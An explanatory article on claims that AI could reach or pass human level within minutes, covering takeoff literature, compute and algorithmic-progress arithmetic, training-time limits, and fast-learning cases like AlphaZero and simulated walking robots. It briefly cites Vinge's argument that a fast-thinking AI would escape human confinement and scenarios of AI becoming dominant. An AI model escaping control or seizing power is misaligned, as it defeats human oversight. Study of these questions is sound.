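# How fast could a learning AI system reach human-level intelligence, and how can claims of a sudden jump be judged?

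## What is being claimed when someone says an AI could reach human level within minutes?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that this period could be short, and a few of them have spoken of days, hours or even minutes. They mostly argue from feedback, in which a machine that is good enough at designing machines designs a better one, and the better one does the same again. A different claim, easily confused with this one, is that a learning system could rise from well below human level to human level in minutes. As of October 2026, nobody has documented a system that has done either. The literature consists of arguments, classifications and stories, along with one famous magazine quotation whose supposed speaker denied it.

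### Some terms from machine learning

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. A *model* is a program that takes an input, such as a question or a chess position, and computes an output using a very large set of numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets the weights. In the simplest case, the weights start as random values. The training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When there is no right answer to copy, the model tries actions, and the program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a good score more likely. A *training run* is one such process from start to finish.

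*Inference* means using the trained model to get answers or actions. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a chatbot that is told a fact in a conversation usually keeps it only as text it can reread.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The same amount of compute can take more or less time depending on how many chips share the work. A job that takes one chip a thousand hours might take a thousand chips about an hour, if it divides cleanly among them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence for a system's capability, meaning what it can do. Whether a human-level score amounts to human-level intelligence depends on what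 one means by intelligence.

### Four things the claim leaves open

The claim that an AI could reach human level within minutes leaves open what the system can do at the start, what counts as human level, how the time is measured, and how the system improves.

A claim that an AI could reach human level within minutes is surprising only if the system starts far below that level. Any system that reaches human level must cross that threshold at some moment, and the last small improvement could take minutes even if the whole process took fifty years. The claim is therefore much more surprising for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, than for a finished model that already writes software after years of research and a long training run.

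The end point is just as unclear. "Human level" can mean matching people at one board game, on a list of exams, or at every mental task a person can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set his human baseline at the intellectual capabilities of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country, which is a higher standard than an adult without them. He also fixed the baseline at its 2014 level, and an adult using the AI tools of 2026 is presumably some way above it.

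The claim also depends on how time is measured. "Minutes" most naturally means wall-clock time, the time that passes for people watching, however many machines run at once. But some writers mean the time that passes for the machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He was arguing that confinement would fail, since the prisoner would have years to think of a way out. At that ratio, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds of outside time, so "years of study" and "half a minute" could describe the same event. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would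 add up to any human insight.

A claim can also count only the training time. If a training run takes an hour, an observer may report that the system learned its skill in an hour and leave out the years people spent inventing the method and building the machines.

The two claims differ mainly in their mechanism. A system can gain capability because training changes its weights, because its owners run it on more or faster hardware, because it gets access to new information or tools, or because human engineers or the system itself redesign it. Nearly every argument for a very fast rise relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A system has to be good at AI research before it can do this, so recursive self-improvement is a natural explanation for a rise from about human level upward but a poor one for a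 rise that starts at the level of a small child.

One reply with some force is that machine abilities are uneven. A program might be excellent at optimising algorithms but hopeless at office politics or greasing a car, so the feedback from self-improvement could begin before anyone would call the program human-level overall. The starting point would still be high, because the program would need to do at least one difficult intellectual job about as well as experts do.

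### The timescales that people have stated

Most histories begin with the British mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument includes no timescale, so the explosion could take an afternoon or a century, depending on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

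Good did offer dates, and Muehlhauser (2016) found several of them while tracing many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years. These forecasts concern when the machine arrives, so errors in them don't show that he was wrong about how long the ascent would last.

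The 1962 text is unusual because it starts far below human level. Good's first goal was a machine with no more inborn potential than a lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would come next and cost many times as much. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would yield a baby Newton, which people would then educate and teach how it was built. Good thought the last step to human potential might be small, but he measured that step in money and still expected an education to follow it.

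*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, attributed a forecast to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. According to the forecast, a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years and be able to read Shakespeare and tell a joke. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months after that. Other researchers Darrach consulted thought the timetable was wishful, and many asked for 15 years instead.

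As Muehlhauser documents, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind the robot, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and gave Alan Turing the first name Ronald. Minsky later recalled having been more cautious, which is hard to check, so his view in 1970 remains uncertain, but the quotation is not reliable evidence of it. Even in this unusually bold early forecast, AI takes years to reach human level and months to go far beyond it.

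Vinge was more definite about dates than about speed. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought the change that followed might come "in the blink of an eye" and would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and answered that he had only analogies to go on, chiefly the rise of humankind. He credited the picture of great changes within hours to a story by the novelist Greg Bear. Vinge also joked about the arrival itself, imagining researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. He gave no argument for this scenario, but it is a rare case of a serious author picturing a leap from far below human level.

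In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast ascent, taking hours or weeks rather than years or decades. His favourite comparison was a nuclear pile. Below a threshold, each reaction sets off, on average, fewer than one other and the process dies away; just above it, the process grows without limit. He also suggested that large amounts of unused computing power might be available when the right program arrived. Finally, he argued that a modest change in design might bring a huge change in capability, because humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees genetically but vastly in what they can do. This comparison concerns how large a design change has to be, not how long it takes to find, and evolution took millions of years to find this one. In a later monograph, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the issue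 as a question about the returns on reinvesting cognitive work, which he called an open problem.

Bostrom's book supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. All three are measured from the human baseline to superintelligence, so calling a takeoff fast doesn't indicate how long the machine took to reach the baseline. The classes only sort possible takeoffs by duration, and including "minutes" in the fastest class is not a forecast that a takeoff will take minutes. Bostrom argued separately that a slow takeoff is the less likely kind, using an equation in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. He acknowledged that a transition of such speed and size "lacks precedent outside myth and religion".

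One of his reasons shows how much the claim depends on which stretch of progress it covers. He suggested that a human-level machine that reads very fast would learn a great deal very quickly once it had access to the internet. An obvious objection is that such a machine would have done most of its reading before it reached human level. Developers now build language models in this order, training them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models are good at anything. Builders who have already used up this easy source of improvement cannot get a later jump from it.

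The best-known version of the claim that gives a number of minutes is a fictional story by Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*. In 2015 he imagined a computer that, after decades of work, comes to understand the world as well as a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, so it must pass the adult human level during that hour. Ninety minutes later it is a superintelligence, 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Of all the well-known statements, this comes closest to "human level within minutes", but Urban meant it as an illustration of what recursive self-improvement could look like and did not derive the figures from any measurement or model.

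A year later, Sotala (2016) gave a more careful treatment in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, drawing on research into how human experts acquire their skills. He considered an objection from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty grows so quickly in any forecast that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Sotala replied that limits to prediction may well exist without humans being anywhere near them, and he cited amateur forecasters who had beaten professional analysts with access to classified data. He concluded that scenarios in which AI systems become major or dominant actors within days or weeks remain "within the range of plausibility", because nobody has a meaningful lower bound on the time required. That is a fair reason to consider such scenarios possible but a weak reason to expect them, since we would also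 lack a lower bound if nobody understood the process very well.

| Source | Starts from | Ends at | Time stated | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | a machine better than anyone at all intellectual work | still better machines | none | argument |
| Darrach, 1970 | an average human (in words Minsky denied) | genius, then beyond calculation | a few months for each step | disputed forecast |
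| Vinge, 1993 | the first superhuman intelligence | a "Post-Human era" | loosely, from a blink to a month or two | argument by analogy |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | an AI able to improve itself | far beyond everything else around | hours or weeks | argument |
| Bostrom, 2014 | the human baseline | superintelligence | minutes to days, if fast | classification |
| Urban, 2015 | a four-year-old child | 170,000 times a human | an hour, then 90 minutes | story |
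| Sotala, 2016 | below human level | a dominant actor in the world | days or weeks not ruled out | argument |

Good, Vinge, Bostrom and the words in *Life* all place the start of the fast stage at human level or above. Yudkowsky places it wherever self-improvement takes hold, which need not be exactly at human level. The confusion arises because "human level" is the end of one stage and the start of the next. A reader who remembers that takeoff might take minutes, but forgets where it starts, ends up believing that a machine could go from nothing to human level in minutes. Bostrom's classes don't support that idea.

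### Rapid, sudden or explosive

Yudkowsky has since suggested defining rapid capability gain without reference to human level. He uses the term for going from being able to do "moderately neat" things that affect the world without transforming it to being able to destroy the world, quickly in absolute terms. He doubts that "subhuman" is the right starting point, because machines surpass people at some tasks before others. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It is far better than any human at those games and can do nothing else, so asking whether it is subhuman isn't useful. On Yudkowsky's definition, a program that goes from beginner to champion at chess in an afternoon has not made a rapid capability gain, because its effect on the world has barely changed.

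His colleague Rob Bensinger defines three terms, each a special case of the one before. Rapid capability gain is fast progress, by whatever route, from AI with fairly low impact to AI with enormous impact. A hard takeoff is a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous, meaning it breaks from the earlier trend. An intelligence explosion is a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement. "FOOM", a word common in online debates, means the same thing as intelligence explosion.

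Distinguishing speed from discontinuity is useful because each can occur without the other. If a measure of capability doubles every day, it grows about a billionfold in 30 days, but it never jumps, because its growth rate stays the same. A measure that grows slowly for years and then gains ten years' worth of progress in one year has jumped, even though it took a year to do so.

Other writers use these terms differently from Bensinger. Many use "intelligence explosion" for any sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement, whether or not it breaks the trend, and some speak of a slow one without contradiction. "Hard takeoff" often refers only to duration, which can be anything from minutes to months. A six-month ascent would be hard in that usage and moderate in Bostrom's, while classifying it under Bensinger's definitions would require knowing the earlier trend.

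## How long does it take a learning system to gain a capability, and what sets the limit?

How long an AI system takes to gain a capability depends mostly on what has to change. Training a large model from scratch can take months. Adjusting the weights of a trained model is faster, and giving it new text or connecting it to better software takes almost no time. These methods are faster because they build on what the model learned in its original training.

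### From months of training to instant gains

*Pretraining* is the long training run in which a network with random weights learns to predict text, images or other recorded data. For the largest models it takes months. It changes every weight, and the gain lasts because developers can store and copy the finished weights. The supply of compute and good data limits how far pretraining can go, and each additional unit of compute improves the model less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and estimated how the score rises with compute when the training method stays the same. In its model, raising the score by a fixed amount always requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Without better methods, going from OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025) would have taken about 500 times as much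 compute, according to an estimate based on the average of three model families. The estimates for the individual families range from about 190 to 6,300 times.

After pretraining, developers usually continue with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns by trial and error as a program or a person grades its attempts. This stage typically takes days or weeks, although developers publish little about it. The gain lasts because the training changes the model's weights. Reinforcement learning requires reliable grades and a model that succeeds at least occasionally, because a model that always fails gets no useful signal.

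A learning system also needs time to make its attempts. If one attempt takes an hour and the model needs 500 successive updates, each using attempts by the latest version, the process takes about three weeks, no matter how many attempts run in parallel. Engineers can shorten this somewhat by also using attempts from slightly older versions. Board games avoid most of the delay because a computer can play a whole game very quickly, which helped AlphaZero learn so fast.

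Human experts face a similar constraint. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, become good at their work, while intelligence analysts and stock brokers mostly don't. Analysts may never learn whether a judgement was right. A machine that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty when the results of its actions take months to appear.

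*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, such as a few thousand legal summaries. It takes hours, sometimes minutes, and the change lasts until further training overwrites it. A few thousand examples can't teach a model much about a subject it knows nothing about, so fine-tuning works best when the model already has most of the necessary knowledge and the examples show which part of it to use. Training too heavily on a narrow set can also damage other abilities.

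A model can learn from its prompt, the text that a user gives it, without any change to its weights. If the prompt contains ten sentences in an invented code with their translations, a good model may be able to translate an eleventh. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it takes seconds to minutes. As the model reads the examples, it computes temporary internal values that influence what it writes afterwards. It loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in the prompt. The amount of text that fits into a prompt limits this kind of learning, as does the model's skill at using examples, which it acquired over months of training.

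The quickest gains involve no learning. An engineer can give the model a calculator, a search engine or a better *harness*, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. A user can also use more inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such inference-time methods as a way to improve capabilities after training.

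Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. Making twenty attempts at once then raises the success rate to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The extra attempts don't help on a problem the model never solves, and they help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. The improvement lasts only while someone supplies the tools or the extra compute.

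Copying a trained model can also look like very fast learning. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, would cross a 25-gigabyte-per-second network link in under three minutes. The receiving machine would then have abilities that took months of training to learn.

### How to calculate the length of a training run

A simple formula gives the length of a run:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)**

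Training an ordinary *dense* model, in which every weight takes part in every calculation, takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Utilisation, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, is well below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several times more than the largest run known in late 2024. The developer has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the 16-bit speed that *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

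To finish in ten minutes, the developer would need about 21,000 times the throughput, a method that needs about 21,000 times less calculation, or some combination of the two. If it relied only on more chips, it would need about 2.1 billion of them, and someone would first have to make them. It would still use about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1.2 billion at the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote.

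Smaller jobs take much less time. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens requires about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight of the same chips would take a little over three and a half hours, and the whole cluster has enough throughput to do the arithmetic in about a second.

Old models have become quick to train for the same reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, lists a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University that took 21 days and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. One modern chip at 40% utilisation could do that much arithmetic in 135 seconds. A real run would take longer, because models of that type process words strictly in order, but reaching a very old level of ability within minutes is no longer remarkable.

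Developers have mostly used faster chips to train bigger models, and their largest runs have become longer. Across 38 large language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects this growth to end because developers who wait can start with better methods and chips, so a later run may overtake one already under way.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast methods and hardware improve. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. Starting a day later makes the whole run slightly more productive but leaves one day less before the deadline. The gain and the loss are equal when the run lasts 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. On past trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027. The length of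 a run is therefore partly a commercial choice and doesn't show that learning has to be slow.

### How many years of progress is a factor of 21,000?

Researchers usually measure *algorithmic progress* as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, a 21,000-fold reduction takes ln(21,000)/ln(*r*) years, which is about nine years if *r* is 3 and five and a half if *r* is 6.

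*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three popular figures that are close to each other. Epoch AI found that the required training compute halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed a fourfold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, reports a threefold improvement a year.

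The three figures don't measure the same thing, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *The Price of Progress* tracks the cost of running models at a given benchmark score, which can fall without an equal fall in the cost of training them. The paper looks only at open models, to control for the effects of competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined that estimate with three for training. These come from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, image recognition, and retraining old network designs. His central estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, though he notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

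Ho and colleagues estimated a higher rate, a sixfold improvement in methods each year. They estimated how capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, then attributed any improvement that compute couldn't explain to better methods. They had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the models with the best scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

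The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has yet used to reach a given capability level. The 60× figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of different levels. It also measures how fast latecomers can repeat an achievement, which may be easier than getting there first. Latecomers can, for example, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation.

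| Estimate | Yearly improvement (range) | Years to a factor of 21,000 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, four estimates pooled | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 11 (5–24) |
| *The Price of Progress*, running costs | 3× | 9 |
| Epoch AI, in its analysis of run lengths | 3× (2–6×) | 9 (5.5–14) |
| Ho and colleagues, best scores | 6× (1–50×) | 5.5 (2.5–never) |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9× (3–40×) | 4.5 (2.7–9) |
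| MIRI, catch-up | 60× | 2.4 |

Even the ranges may be too narrow, because they assume that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a training run, whatever its size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old network designs with and without particular innovations. They found that the reduction depends heavily on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, less than the gain from hardware in the same period. The innovations that help equally at every size together gave a reduction of only 2.6 times.

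Most of the measured gain at 2023 scales came from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. This change accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of several hundred. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so it was much smaller at the sizes people could afford when the design was new. Someone who expects a sudden leap could fairly cite the transformer as a precedent, but developers got its full benefit only after years of building larger clusters.

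What these studies measure is also in doubt. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. If better data is the main cause, a system can't get the gain just by devising a better algorithm, because somebody has to find, clean or generate the data.

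More computing power would shorten the wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the computation done per day has grown roughly 3.6-fold. If methods also improved threefold a year, the combined gain would reach a factor of 21,000 in a little over four years. A developer in the early 2030s could then repeat the 145-day run in ten minutes if both trends continued and the run could be divided perfectly among any number of chips, which isn't possible in practice.

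### Why the arithmetic allows for hours

The best argument for much faster learning starts with the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. His uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. At that rate, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in the thirty years, or about 950 million seconds, it takes a newborn to become an educated thirty-year-old.

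The cluster of 100,000 chips could do that much calculation in roughly seven hours. If the true rate were 10¹³ FLOP per second, it would take about four minutes, and at 10¹⁷ about a month. On the central figure, a person's whole upbringing uses 1/500 as much calculation as the 145-day run. If that figure is right, a learner can reach human level with an amount of calculation that a large AI company could do in an afternoon.

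This is a good reason not to rule out learning in hours, but the comparison covers only the amount of arithmetic. The conclusion depends mostly on Carlsmith's condition about having the right software, and nobody knows an algorithm that turns 10²⁴ FLOP and thirty years of sights and sounds into an adult's abilities. Evolution also shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over an enormous number of lives, so the brain doesn't start out like a network with random weights. The 10²⁴ FLOP don't include that search.

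Experience may also have to come in order. At Carlsmith's rate, the cluster is equivalent to 40,000 brains, so it could fit thirty years of experience into seven hours in two ways. It could run one brain at about 40,000 times normal speed, which requires the chips to exchange results extremely quickly. Or it could run 40,000 brains at normal speed for seven hours each and merge what they have learned. The second way is much easier to build, but merging what 40,000 infants learn in their first seven hours wouldn't produce an adult's knowledge, because most of what a person learns at twenty depends on what they learned at ten.

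Some critics have added that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which can only happen so fast. Sotala replied in 2016 that records can provide a good deal of feedback. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and they spend more time on this than on playing live opponents. A machine could study a vast number of such games at once, and learn about people in a similar way from videos, forums and scientific papers. He accepted that physics would probably need new experiments.

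Language models have largely confirmed his point, but it settles little about how fast a system can learn. Developers can train models on recordings instead of waiting for events to happen, but processing the recordings still takes months.

### Why more chips stop helping

Training changes the weights in a series of small steps, and the chips compute each step from a *batch* of data. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so it can't begin until that one ends. Adding chips lets a developer process a bigger batch in the same time, but how much this speeds up training depends on how much the bigger batch improves each step.

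A batch works rather like the sample in an opinion poll. It gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Beyond a certain size, called the *critical batch size*, there is little noise left to remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula for this that other researchers conjectured in 2018:

**progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)**

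When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91%, so ten times the computation yields less than twice the progress. The noise scale rises as a model improves, so larger batches are more useful later in a run but help little early on.

Each step also contains a chain of calculations, because a large network has many layers and each layer needs the output of the one before it. Even a very small calculation takes a few microseconds on a chip, and sending the result to another chip takes about as long. These delays, known as *latency*, hardly matter at present because the calculations take milliseconds. They would matter a great deal if a developer divided the work among so many chips that each had very little to calculate.

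Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived a formula for the resulting minimum training time of dense models, which applies directly to the 145-day run. With about 20 tokens of data per weight, which they take as the most efficient balance, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 2 trillion weights on 41 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, this takes about 10 million steps. The model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs four operations in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds per operation, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the full run takes at least about ten hours, however many chips the developer has.

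Cutting the run to about ten hours would require more than 13 million chips, even if all of them worked at full speed. Utilisation would start to fall well before that, because chips would spend more of their time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, for a three-month run on H100 machines, this decline starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold shrinks with the square of the time available, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach it if shortened to about two weeks. A developer could therefore cut the 145 days to roughly 14 with ten times as many chips, with diminishing returns beyond that. For a ten-minute run, latency alone caps the total at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than the original run.

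These limits are approximate. The paper's compute figures could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which would change the shortest possible time by a factor of about three to ten. Better connections might cut latency tenfold, reducing the ten hours to one. Networks with fewer, wider layers would have a shorter chain in each step. The largest uncertainty is how quickly batch size can grow with model size. Under one relation, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the point at which utilisation falls would be about five orders of magnitude higher in the paper's simulation, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that relation rather optimistic.

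The same formula gives a minimum training time of about 27 minutes for a dense model trained with the brain's budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, or under three minutes if latency is cut tenfold. Hardware would therefore allow a learner with the brain's apparent efficiency to finish in less than an hour. But the calculation assumes a network that learns by today's methods, and no such network has reached an adult's range of abilities with anywhere near so little compute.

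## What do the fastest documented cases of machine learning show?

Programs have learned to play chess at championship level in hours and to walk, in simulation, in under a minute. These are elapsed times, not the total amount of practice the programs got. If ten thousand copies of a robot practise side by side for an hour, the system gets more than a year of practice. Most of the record times look less sudden when one counts this practice, and even less sudden when one also counts the human work that came before it.

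### Championship chess in four hours

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. According to the blog post *More AI self-training victories* (2017), the program played nearly five million games in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move, and then beat an earlier version, which had learned from human games, by 100 games to none. If a game lasts 200 moves, five million games played one after another would take more than twelve years, so DeepMind must have run something like 1,500 games at a time.

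AlphaZero followed in December. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns. Its neural network takes a position and computes a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search procedure uses these numbers to explore 800 lines of play, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the weights so that the move probabilities shift toward the search's choice and the estimate shifts toward the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger. This feedback loop improves AlphaZero's play but does not change the learning algorithm that DeepMind wrote.

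In games at one second a move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It took less than two hours to overtake the leading shogi program. After the full nine hours of chess training, it played Stockfish 100 times at a minute a move, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games played in the first four hours. Over the full nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years.

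AlphaZero received the exact rules but no human games or opening theory. It used the rules to work out the position after any move it considered and to score every finished game without error. It also had many predecessors. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, a learning program from 1995 that won 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program, and Giraffe, which reached roughly the standard of an international master in 2015. AlphaZero's algorithm was a generalised version of the one DeepMind had built for Go.

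The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong. "General" here refers to the method, since the same design and nearly the same settings work for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi.

### Walking in under a minute

A robot's body is much harder to simulate than a chessboard, but graphics chips (GPUs) have made the same approach work. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal on a single workstation GPU. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and to handle stairs, slopes and obstacles in under twenty. Earlier projects on difficult terrain had needed 12 to 120 hours.

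The simulation contained 4,096 robots that shared one set of weights. Each robot took 24 steps, each lasting a fiftieth of a second, and the program then adjusted the weights using all the results. This cycle ran 1,500 times, which gave each robot 12 minutes of practice and all of them together about 34 days. Time passed at roughly the normal rate for each robot, so nearly all of the speed came from having so many of them.

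Adding robots helps only up to a point. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the total practice per update constant, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of experience, and performance dropped sharply beyond a certain number of robots. The method needs about half a second of unbroken experience to link an action to its consequences. Educating 40,000 infants for seven hours each would run into the same problem on a larger scale.

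This training also relied on human design. The researchers hand-tuned the weights of the score's nine parts, which included rewards for following the commanded speed and penalties for collisions and jerky movement. They also built a course that became harder as a robot succeeded. They capped the real ANYmal's speed at 0.6 metres per second because its map of its surroundings was less accurate than the simulated one. Other robots had to be trained separately, and the two-legged Cassie also needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

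Humanoid robots, too, have been trained quickly. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used one consumer GPU to train thousands of simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground despite random pushes. The resulting controllers worked on real robots.

The fastest case, reported more recently in *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), is a humanoid that learned to walk in 46 seconds on four H100 chips. The system first learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's body will respond to an action. The controller then practices mostly in this model, which runs about 65 times faster than the simulator. This let it reach the target with an eighth of the simulator steps that Seo and colleagues' method needed.

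The 46 seconds don't include starting and compiling the software, which takes 20 seconds to three minutes. The target was also modest, at 0.95 on a speed-following measure that goes up to 2, and the ground varied in height by only a few centimetres. Bohlinger and Peters have tested the controller only in simulation.

That last limitation matters because training is one step in a longer cycle. Seo and colleagues describe a process in which engineers train a controller, try it on a robot, find errors in the simulation, correct them and train again. Cutting the training step to a minute helps, but someone still has to work out why the robot failed.

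### Adapting in minutes after a century of practice

AlphaZero and the walking robots learned one task each. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent designed to pick up new tasks quickly. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects can disappear or turn into other objects when they touch. The rules for this change from task to task, and AdA often can't see them, so it has to experiment. Each task consists of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory of the earlier ones.

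The team compared AdA with human players on 30 new, hand-designed tasks. Over as many as 13 trials, lasting less than nine minutes in total, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as the humans'. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players complained of lag. AdA's weights stayed fixed throughout, so this was in-context learning.

AdA acquired this ability to learn quickly during a training run of 100 billion steps, with tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. The run lasted about 420 years in simulated time if a step means one decision by the agent, or more than a century if it means one frame of the simulation.

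AdA solved some tasks that the humans couldn't, probably because those tasks demanded precise control. But it failed others, including one that people managed, in which a player has to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world, so its fast learning seems to depend on a new task being made of familiar parts. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has since tested newer AI systems in a similar way, by giving them unfamiliar games to work out.

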